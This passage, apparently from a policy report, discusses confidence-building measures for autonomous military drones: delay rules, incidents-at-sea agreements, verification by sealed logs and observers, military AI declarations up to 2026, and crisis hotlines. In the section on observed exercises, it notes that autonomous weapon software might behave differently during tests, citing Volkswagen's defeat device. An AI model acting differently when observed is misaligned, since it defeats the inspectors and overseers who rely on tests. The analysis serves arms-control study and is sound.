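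The same afternoon also showed how a one-sided delay can fail. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges did not. Regulators initially thought this mismatch made the disruption worse, Euromoney's *FX comment* reports. In June 2010, they approved a common rule requiring every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The current version, described in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), first gives the market 15 seconds to correct itself.

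No authority can stop both sides in a battle at once, as the Chicago exchange stopped its traders. All E-Mini trading went through that exchange, so it could stop everyone at the same instant, and no one could gain by trading during the pause. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 share trades from that afternoon because the prices were absurd, but no one can reverse the sinking of a ship. Missiles already in the air will keep flying during a pause, and either side can use the time to reload or move into a better position.

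Low prices also gave investors a reason to come back and buy, whereas losses in battle tend to make people want revenge. A five-second pause was long enough for trading computers, but a commander could learn almost nothing in that time. The nearest military equivalent would be for each side to program its craft to stop firing after an event both can observe, such as the loss of a third drone, and wait several minutes for orders. Each side would then have to decide whether to rely on the other to stop.

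### When it pays to wait

Suppose two navies each choose whether their drones will return fire at once or wait 60 seconds for human approval. In the earlier example, where a reply came every two seconds, this wait would stretch ten replies from 20 seconds to ten minutes. The table gives the first navy's expected loss from each combination of choices, in illustrative units. The second navy's losses are the same with the roles reversed.

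| | Second navy waits | Second navy fires at once |
|---|---|---|
| **First navy waits** | 2 | 30 |
| **First navy fires at once** | 5 | 20 |

Both navies do best when both wait, because people then have time to stop most accidental battles. A navy that waits alone does worst, since it loses ships while its officers are still checking the alarm. Waiting is the better choice for a navy that expects the other to wait (a loss of 2 instead of 5), but firing at once is better if it expects the other to do the same (a loss of 20 instead of 30). Either pattern can therefore last, even though losses are ten times as high when both fire at once.

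Let *q* be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting has the lower expected loss when 2*q* + 30(1 − *q*) is less than 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be greater than 10/13, or about 77%. If two navies were each 70% sure that the other would wait, both would fire immediately.

A navy whose forces are more likely to survive a first attack needs less confidence that its rival will wait. If its loss from waiting alone falls from 30 to 21, it needs to be only 25% sure that the rival will wait. If that loss falls to 15, waiting is better whatever the rival does, and the navy can adopt the delay without an agreement. A fleet might become more survivable by putting cheap drones in front and keeping its crewed ships well back.

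The game changes if firing at once on a waiting rival destroys much of its fleet and leaves the attacker with a loss of only 1. Each navy then does better by firing at once whatever the other does, and a promise to wait will not hold without some penalty for breaking it. This is a serious concern in the western Pacific. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) argues that victory in naval missile warfare is likely to go to whichever side first attacks effectively, and that the Chinese navy relies especially heavily on missiles. Delays are easier to justify for small patrol drones than for missiles, because the drones can't destroy a fleet.

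### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Encounter rules are meant to prevent the alarm. In the 1960s, Soviet bombers flew low over American aircraft carriers, and American and Soviet warships bumped each other and practised attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes near the carrier USS *Essex*, killing its crew. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* records that the United States had proposed talks two months earlier. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

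*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the main duties. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a risk of collision, keep out of the way of vessels that are launching aircraft, and use agreed signals to tell each other what they are doing. They must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Aircraft must not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must also give advance notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement reduces how often a captain has to decide whether a bomber flying straight at him is bluffing, although it does not guarantee him any particular number of minutes to decide.

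Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Chance alone would almost never produce a year with only 40 incidents if the average were still 100, so something had changed. The agreement may not have been the only cause, since relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving. Better relations are a harder explanation to apply to Pedrozo's example from October 1973. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, when the superpowers were backing opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred.

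The agreement's annual meetings probably helped it last. The naval officers who ran them included some who might have to apply the rules at sea (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). In 1980, after an incident involving the landing ship USS *Harlan County*, a Pentagon lawyer warned against a response that Moscow could treat as a breach of the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes how his argument won and the American delegation raised the complaint at the annual meeting two weeks later. The Americans refused the usual lavish social events that year because relations were so bad, but they still held the meeting.

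The rules were much less effective when a government broke them on purpose. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters Moscow claimed. The captains understood each other, but their governments disagreed about whether foreign warships had a right to pass through. The governments settled the dispute in 1989 by agreeing on a common interpretation of the law.

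### The rules of 1989 and 2014

The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1989, extended the same approach to land forces and to new kinds of interference. It covered straying into the other side's territory, using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting operations in areas both sides had marked for special caution, and interfering dangerously with command networks. It also gave units radio frequencies and set phrases for contacting each other on the spot. The provisions on lasers and command networks suit automated forces especially well, because a blinded sensor or a jammed link can leave a drone acting on bad information.

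The United States and China adopted their own rules for air and sea encounters in November 2014 and added a section on encounters between aircraft in 2015. The rules draw on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies had approved earlier in 2014. They are voluntary, and Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls them ambiguous. Dangerous encounters have continued. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

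Two years before the 2014 rules, Pedrozo argued against an American agreement with China. Some of his reasons are now out of date, such as his claim that the Chinese navy was too weak for the United States to treat it as an equal, but two still matter. The first is that the governments disagree about what foreign militaries may do within 200 nautical miles of a coast, and so about who is provoking whom. The second is that much of the harassment came from vessels that navy-to-navy rules would not cover. In 2009, three Chinese government ships and two cargo ships harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. The cargo ships forced it to make an emergency stop by halting in front of it.

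The rules also have gaps for uncrewed craft. The 2014 rules rely on international definitions under which a warship has a crew, so Shugart concludes that they appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Their guidance to commanders is not to point lasers at people, but it doesn't cover blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its controls. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart argues that the fighter's conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

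### An agreement for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement to fill this gap. It could be legally binding or a set of written commitments. The table covers its main provisions and the two measures they suggest alongside it, markings and off-limits areas.

| Provision | What it would require | How it could protect decision time | How it could fail |
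|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Autonomous craft move and respond in agreed ways | Fewer manoeuvres look like attacks | A side gains by breaking the rules |
| Notice of deployments | Governments share information about autonomous craft they may send to disputed areas | Commanders can prepare for an encounter in advance | Notice reveals military plans |
| Consultation | Militaries discuss incidents, possibly over a hotline | Officers can ask what happened before responding | The fighting moves faster than the conversation |
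| Shooting second | Armed craft fire only if someone fires at them | Neither side's craft starts a battle | Software wrongly detects an attack |
| Markings | Craft show how autonomous they are | An observer can judge how they may react | Markings are easy to fake or misread |
| Off-limits areas | Autonomous craft stay out of agreed places | Distance delays any clash | Both sides claim the same waters |

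The rules of the road are easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, because a rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance but cannot see its code. Horowitz and Scharre say that the best rules would be self-enforcing, because breaking them would hurt the side that did so. They give the example of protecting soldiers who surrender, since an army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

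A rule that is not self-enforcing can collapse in wartime, as happened with submarines in the First World War. The old law of naval warfare limited how warships could attack merchant vessels, but a submarine had to surface to comply, which exposed it to attack. A rule requiring an armed drone to approach an unknown ship slowly and identify itself could easily fail in wartime too, though it might work well enough in peacetime.

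A government can adopt the shoot-second rule without an agreement by announcing that its craft will defend themselves but never fire first. If every navy followed the rule and every sensor worked, no autonomous craft would start a battle. But a drone that mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile will fire at a ship that has done nothing. The rule also has to define what counts as being fired at, since an opponent could disable a drone with jamming, a laser or a net. The safest version would allow a drone to respond only after a second craft or a human operator had confirmed physical damage. This would allow time for the check, though the owner might lose the drone.

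Markings that show whether a craft is autonomous are more doubtful, because a craft that can switch between remote control and autonomy could display the wrong signal, either by accident or because a government intended it. Horowitz and Scharre note that military operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign captain would know much less about them. CNAS's 2024 report lists both a craft's autonomy and its rules for opening fire among the things a rival can't readily verify. It favours rules about what others can see, such as position, speed, lights and, in some cases, weapons.

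In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Lauren Kahn, an American researcher on military technology, also calls for an autonomous incidents agreement. It would establish who is responsible when an autonomous system is involved in a skirmish and give governments a procedure for dealing with the result. Nobody has yet tested any version of the agreement at sea.

### What an uncrewed vessel would have to do

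Workable rules would first require an uncrewed vessel to be easy to identify. It would show standard lights, make standard sound signals and broadcast its identity and position by radio. It would also need a frequency on which a foreign captain could reach either its operator or a system able to answer. Ships now use such calls to settle who will turn and in which direction, so a captain who got no answer would have to guess what the uncrewed vessel was going to do.

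The vessel would also have to follow the international collision regulations, which assume that someone is on board and require a proper lookout by sight and hearing. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how a vessel without a crew could meet that requirement, or the duty to help people in danger at sea. Cameras and microphones might count as a lookout if states agreed. For rescues, a realistic rule might require the vessel to report the emergency, stay nearby and drop a life raft if it carried one.

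Shugart suggests a new signal that a government could use to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. The warning could give nearby ships time to move away and help their commanders see the craft's behaviour as a malfunction. It would have to work when the main communications link had failed, perhaps through a separate beacon that started automatically. A government could also abuse the signal by sending a drone into a rival's formation and claiming to have lost control of it. Rivals would soon stop believing repeated claims, especially if the drones kept ending up where they were useful to that government.

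Other ships, in turn, would have to avoid blinding the vessel's navigation sensors, jamming its controls or boarding it without permission. At present, a navy can describe a seizure as a safety measure. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, China claimed to be protecting ships when it took an American underwater drone in December 2016, and Iran gave the same reason when it seized an American surface drone in 2022. Both countries returned the drones, but American specialists found that sensitive camera equipment was missing from the one Iran had taken.

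### Rules that protect crews

The strongest reason to doubt these proposals is that the old rules protected sailors and pilots. A captain who rammed a foreign warship in 1975 risked drowning his own crew, and the officers at the annual meetings knew people who might die in the next collision. Uncrewed craft remove much of that danger. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* notes that drones reduce the need for a state to risk its own personnel and change how states signal to each other. A government that loses only a machine may see little reason to accept limits on what its machines do, or on what its forces do to a rival's machines.

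Governments may even want to keep the option of attacking drones. Shugart describes uncrewed craft as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a state can destroy one to show resolve without killing anybody. A strict rule against attacking drones would remove that option and might leave leaders to choose between doing nothing and shooting at people. But attacking a drone is safe only if both sides see the act the same way. CGSR (2025), which studies uncrewed vessels in confrontations short of war, warns that an encounter may suddenly escalate if one side misjudges how the other will respond to limited aggression.

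Experts tested such rules in 2023 at a workshop partly funded by Founders Pledge. In the scenario, set in 2030, China and the United States had sent large numbers of autonomous craft to the Spratly Islands. Groups considered how the crisis might develop with different confidence-building measures already in place. Shugart, who helped lead the project, concluded that the measures might do little in a full crisis, when both sides could set them aside, and would be more useful in normal times. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that he still wants the United States and its allies to adopt them even if China refuses.

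The objection is much weaker when an uncrewed craft meets a crewed ship, because people can still die. A drone boat that cuts across a destroyer's path endangers about 300 sailors, and the destroyer's captain may have only a minute to decide whether the boat is carrying explosives. The drone's owner has a good reason to keep it at a distance, since the captain will probably sink it if unsure. Rules for these encounters could be much stricter than rules for two drones meeting in empty water.

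Having no crew also makes one kind of restraint easier. A government could order a cheap drone to hold fire, even if a missile hits it, while officers check whether the attack is real. No government would give a crewed ship that order, and a government will give it to a drone only if it values the extra time more than the drone.

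## Telling rivals how autonomous systems will behave, and proving it

An order to hold fire does more good if the rival knows about it and believes it. A foreign captain who believes that a navy's drones will wait while officers check an alarm has less reason to shoot first, but he could also destroy the drones while they wait. Governments therefore have to decide how much to reveal about their autonomous systems and how to show that what they reveal is true.

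### What a state could disclose

The table runs roughly from the least revealing disclosure to the most.

| Disclosure | What a rival learns | What it could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Who may authorise an attack, and which decisions stay with people | The delays that human approval causes |
| Testing practice | How thoroughly the owner tests its systems and deals with failures | Conditions the owner has not tested |
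| Areas of operation | Where its forces may meet autonomous craft | Gaps in the patrols, and good places to spy on them |
| Markings | Which craft may react without a human | Which craft to deceive, jam or seize |
| Conditions for opening fire | What it can safely do | How close it can come, and how to provoke a shot |
| Logs after an incident | What the craft detected and did | Sensor range, blind spots and reaction times |
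| Code | In principle, how the craft responds to any input | Flaws that could disable a whole fleet |

The United States already publishes some doctrine. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military fields them. A Chinese officer who reads the directive won't learn how much judgment is appropriate, or what a particular drone will do when a patrol boat turns towards it.

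Militaries could disclose test results as AI companies do, in system cards that describe what an AI system is for, how the company tested it and where it fails. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists system cards among six possible measures for reducing the international risks of AI. The others are hotlines, incident sharing, labels showing where AI-generated content came from, joint testing and tabletop exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. A military system card might report that a patrol drone recognises fishing boats reliably by day. Full disclosure would also require reporting that the drone does badly in fog, and a rival could use that information to choose when to approach.

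A government can limit the damage by disclosing outer limits instead of exact settings, like the coastguard that guarantees safety beyond 12 miles and discloses nothing else. It would still have to prove that it meant the promise. A rival can test a threat by sending a cheap drone across the line, but restraint is harder to test, because a government planning a surprise attack would also keep its drones within the limits until it attacked.

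### Why states refuse inspection

The obvious way to prove a promise is to let the rival inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states so often refuse. Inspection must be thorough enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal (the security requirement). If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two states can't make a deal that depends on inspection, even if both would be better off with one.

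A simplified version of their model shows why fast-changing weapons are a problem. Suppose a state receives concessions worth 20 for respecting a limit. Cheating costs it 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60, so the expected gain from cheating is 5. The state loses the concessions if inspectors catch it or if it finishes the weapon, which everyone can then see. Inspectors therefore need only a 17% chance of detecting unfinished work to make cheating unprofitable. If cheating succeeds 30% of the time, the expected gain rises to 17, and inspectors need a 79% chance.

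Suppose that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The two states can then agree on the slow weapon, with a detection rate between 17% and 50%, but not on the fast one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection carried no military risk, the inspected state could allow enough access that cheating was no longer worthwhile, so a deal would always be possible.

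Their most striking case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. He doubted that compliance would lift the sanctions, and he had reason to fear for his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to have him overthrown. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

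Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. A limit on aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain objected to these partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down.

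The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but Washington realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It then proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

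The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, by Coe and Vaynman's count. The rivals had other reasons to arm, so that spending can't all be attributed to fear of inspection. But governments in these cases did turn down inspections out of that fear, sometimes when they had little else to hide.

### Software that changes overnight

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because a warship is large and looks different from a civilian vessel. An armed drone boat resembles both. Satellites can count the boats, but the rule for opening fire is in software that the navy can replace overnight, so an inspector who has read the code can't be sure how the boat will behave the next day.

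A changed rule may also stay hidden until the boat uses it, whereas in the model everyone can see a finished weapon. The cheating state would then lose its concessions only if inspectors caught it. In the example above, they would need an 85% chance of detecting the faster kind of cheating, instead of 79%.

Reading code can also expose more than counting ships does. If inspectors find an image that makes a drone's software overlook a warship, it will probably work against every drone with the same software. Civilian uses add to the difficulty. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find that agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it has spread through both the armed forces and the economy. The same navigation software, for example, could steer a survey vessel or an attack boat.

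States can avoid some of this by making promises about hardware. A boat without a gun or missile launcher can't shoot, whatever software it runs, and the crew of a passing ship can often see whether it has one. If a weapon's firing circuit closes only when a person turns a key, its owner could show inspectors the circuit without showing them the code. Such promises cover only part of a system's behaviour, since an unarmed boat can still ram a ship, but they are much harder to break overnight than promises about software.

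Promises about conduct may also need less proof than disarmament does. The two navies in the earlier example needed to be only about 77% sure of each other to let their drones wait, so evidence that raised their confidence from 70% to 80% would be enough. A government asked to give up its nuclear missiles would want far better evidence.

### When disclosure does not allow prediction

An owner can disclose everything it knows about a system and still be wrong about what the system will do. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test of an American system for detecting people. Engineers trained it for several days on Marines walking around in front of it, then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. An honest report on its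 earlier performance would not have revealed this weakness, because the system had learned to recognise people who were walking.

Large numbers of tests don't solve the problem. If a drone handles 3,000 test encounters without an error, its owner can be about 95% confident that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 such encounters. A fleet of 100 drones with ten encounters each per day could still make an error nearly every day. The estimate also applies only to encounters like those in the tests, and the error rate could be far higher in a storm, or near a kind of boat that the tests left out.

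Full access to the code would not prove how a system will behave either, because an inspector could copy every number in a neural network and still not know how it would respond to a scene nobody had tested it on.

Two systems can also surprise their owners when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software charged about 1.27 times the first's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one passed $23 million before a seller stepped in. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price.

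Navies could make the same kind of mistake even after disclosing their rules in full. Suppose one navy's drones keep 500 metres away from foreign craft and treat anything that follows them through three turns as hostile. Another navy's drones escort foreign craft at 300 metres. When the two meet, the first navy's drone turns away and the other follows. After three turns, the first navy's drone treats the routine escort as hostile.

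Officers who compared the two rules would probably see the danger. But if each navy had ten kinds of craft with five operating modes each, there would be 2,500 pairings to examine, even without accounting for weather or a third craft. The navies could simulate the pairings together, though each would have to supply a realistic copy of its software. A common rule of the road, as in the proposed autonomous incidents agreement, would be simpler because each navy could test its own craft against one standard.

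In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, separates risks that come from the technology itself, such as unreliable performance, from wider risks such as miscalculation and escalation. Exchanging doctrine may reduce miscalculation between two governments, but it won't make a faulty detector reliable. The owner has to address that by testing the detector better or restricting where it operates.

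### Logs, seals and observers

A rival may be able to check some claims without seeing the system's code. One method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

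The log's owner could still rewrite the whole log. To rule this out, the owner can give the rival, or a neutral body, a new fingerprint of the log every minute, which comes to 1,440 fingerprints a day, or about 46 kilobytes. After an incident, the owner releases the record for the three minutes in dispute and keeps the day's other 1,437 minutes secret. The rival then checks the released record against the fingerprints already handed over. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records of this kind in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), with a treaty organisation to hold the fingerprints.

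A match proves only that nobody altered the record after its owner sealed it. The owner could have fed false data into the recorder from the start, which would be easier to arrange before a planned attack than before an accident. The owner could also refuse to release an embarrassing record, although the refusal would look suspicious. A drone that transmits a fingerprint every minute may reveal its position, so a navy might agree to the transmissions for peacetime patrols and stop them in wartime.

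The mathematics behind tamper-evident logs is mature, and web browsers have used such logs for years to help catch fraudulent website certificates. Airliners already carry recorders that survive crashes. The diplomacy is less developed, since no rival militaries are publicly known to exchange sealed records from autonomous weapons. They would first have to agree on what to record, who would hold the fingerprints and which incidents would oblige a government to open the files.

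Fingerprints could also help detect overnight changes. An examiner trusted by both sides would read the software and give the rival only its fingerprint. A secure chip in each drone would then report the fingerprint of the software it was running. Phones and cloud computers already use similar checks. For the checks to work in weapons, the rival would have to trust the chip and believe that the owner had no drones without one. The examiner would also have to approve every update. Coe and Vaynman also suggest third-party monitors as a way around the trade-off, but warn that a state may doubt the monitor's impartiality.

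Observed exercises are the most familiar method. Foreign officers could watch a drone meet a ship, lose its radio link and return home. They would see real equipment at work, but only under the conditions of that day. The software might also behave differently during a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Observers could make such cheating harder by choosing the test and its timing themselves.

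### The Vienna Document as a model

European armies have long experience of observing each other under the Vienna Document, which was first adopted in 1990 and last fully revised in 2011. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia, exchange data about their forces every year. They announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days in advance and invite observers to those of at least 13,000. Each state has to accept up to three inspections a year. A state worried by another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to reply.

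The document requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon in the region to demonstrate it to the other members within a year. Governments could extend this rule to autonomous craft and repeat the demonstration after any update that changes when the craft might open fire.

The thresholds would need more work because they count soldiers and heavy equipment. An exercise with 5,000 small drones and 200 operators could fall below all of them. Counting drones would help a little, but a government could make the same 5,000 remotely piloted drones autonomous by changing their software. A better trigger might be the number of armed craft that operate at once without a pilot for each.

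States have also evaded the existing rules. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700 troops, just below the level that requires observers, but Western governments suspected the real number was much higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia about the forces gathering near its border, and Russia did not answer. Its silence gave other governments another reason for alarm, but the request did not prevent the invasion.

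### What states have accepted for military AI

No agreement on military AI yet provides for data exchanges and inspections like those in the Vienna Document. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsers promise to test their systems rigorously, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These practices should make a system more predictable to its owner, but the declaration does not oblige the owner to show test results to anyone else. The November version dropped the first version's commitment to human control over nuclear use.

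Support for the declarations issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) fell in 2026. More than 50 states endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024 (RSIS, 2026). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at the time, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026). It was the first of the three documents that neither China nor the United States endorsed. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements.

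More countries signed later, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45 by July. It includes Pakistan and Ukraine but not their respective rivals, India and Russia.

A less demanding text has attracted far more states at the UN General Assembly. Resolution 80/58, adopted on 1 December 2025, called for three days of informal discussions on military AI. The vote on the text was 167 to 5, with five abstentions, according to UN records. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. South Korea, which leads the effort with the Netherlands, presented the discussions as one part of a step-by-step process, according to a UN transcript.

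The discussions took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind under UN auspices. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy thinks they could grow into a permanent forum, but expects the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult (*AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). A follow-up resolution in 2026 goes slightly further and provides for a "structured dialogue". *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that 171 states supported it on 30 October in the First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before the full General Assembly votes.

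A dialogue could help governments understand each other's disclosures about how their weapons behave, though it does not oblige them to disclose anything. In October 2026, UNIDIR announced a new forum that will, among other tasks, develop a lexicon of terms such as autonomy and safety, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. A shared lexicon would be useful because two governments might both promise to keep a human in control, when one means that a person approves every shot and the other means that a person launched the drone hours earlier.

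### Binding rules and the states that resist them

Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons instead of more voluntary commitments. By September 2026, more than 70 states had backed a draft set of elements as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules. *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it and that China was among nine that abstained.

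The negotiations were supposed to begin under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting work on a rule book. The members instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

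Of the arguments for binding rules, that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bears most directly on predictability. Excélsior reports that the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled, along with those that target people directly. If a weapon's own users can't foresee what it will do, a rival can't either, so the ban would remove some of the weapons that disclosure cannot make predictable. But a rival would not learn from the ban how the permitted weapons behave, and states would still need a way to check that each weapon met the standard.

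Governments that oppose a treaty have different reasons and tactics. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the Geneva talks but said the American delegation was seeking consensus, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, and some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough.

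China's position has been less clear. It abstained in October, but RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that said in Geneva that they supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, because Beijing favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured". China has also defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper listed being impossible to stop as one of their features, so a ban based on that definition might affect few real weapons.

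Governments rarely argue openly against telling rivals how their weapons behave, since they can keep the information secret. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, but they do not have to publish the results. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, for the reasons that Coe and Vaynman give. But it can also protect a government by hiding that its autonomous weapons are less reliable than its rivals believe, much as Britain wanted to hide its empty stores.

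A rival might learn less from a treaty without verification than from a modest voluntary exchange, such as an annual demonstration and sealed records after collisions. The treaty's main advantage is that it would be harder for a later government to abandon. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration and endorsed the Seoul document in 2024. After a change of president, it voted against resolution 80/58 and declined to sign in A Coruña. A Chinese planner deciding whether to rely on an American promise about drones would have to consider whether the next administration would keep it.

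## Crisis hotlines and their record

Hotlines let governments explain an event while it is happening, which they will sometimes have to do however much they disclose about their weapons in advance. The best known has linked Washington and Moscow since 30 August 1963, though never by the red telephone shown in films. DW's *Ukraine war* describes the original as a telex machine that sent written messages, and RTÉ reports that it is now a secure email link.

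### How the line works

The line is for the two leaders' use, so its operators send a real message only on a leader's authority. Press photographs from 1963 in WBEZ's *World History Moment* show an air force sergeant and an army officer running the American terminal. It was in the Pentagon, with a direct relay to the White House and a backup radio circuit.

Each side writes in its own language, and the receiving side translates. This is slower than a telephone call, but a leader can consider every word before sending it, and translators can check a doubtful phrase against the original.

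To keep messages secret and show where they came from, the two governments originally encrypted them with single-use tapes of random characters. Each government's embassy delivered the tapes the other side needed to read its messages. A message that made sense after decryption had almost certainly come from someone with the matching tape. This did not prove that the leader had approved the text, so each side still had to trust the other to control its own staff.

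Operators test the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour and have used passages of Shakespeare and Chekhov as test messages. With hourly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, compared with 15 days if they tested the line every 30 days. *Call Me Maybe*, a 2023 summary of research by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that a Finnish farmer caused a fault in 1965 by ploughing through the cable.

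### Twelve hours in October 1962

The Washington-Moscow hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a 3,000-word letter proposing a settlement. American officials needed more than 12 hours to process it, according to *In Case of Emergency, the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50* (2013). By the time they had drafted a reply, a tougher message had arrived from Moscow.

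Even routine messages typically took six hours. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and *Call Me Maybe* quotes an official who prayed that the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. Khrushchev eventually answered Kennedy over Radio Moscow because the diplomatic channels were too slow.

Thomas Schelling suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1958, without success. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow accepted an American proposal for one on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) calls it their first bilateral arms control agreement.

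A faster line might also have had drawbacks. Kennedy replied mainly to Khrushchev's first letter and avoided publicly accepting the harsher terms of the second. That could have been harder if Khrushchev had been able to demand an answer within minutes. Miller acknowledges that speed and clarity can be unwelcome when leaders need some ambiguity to back down without losing face.

### Reassurance and threats by hotline

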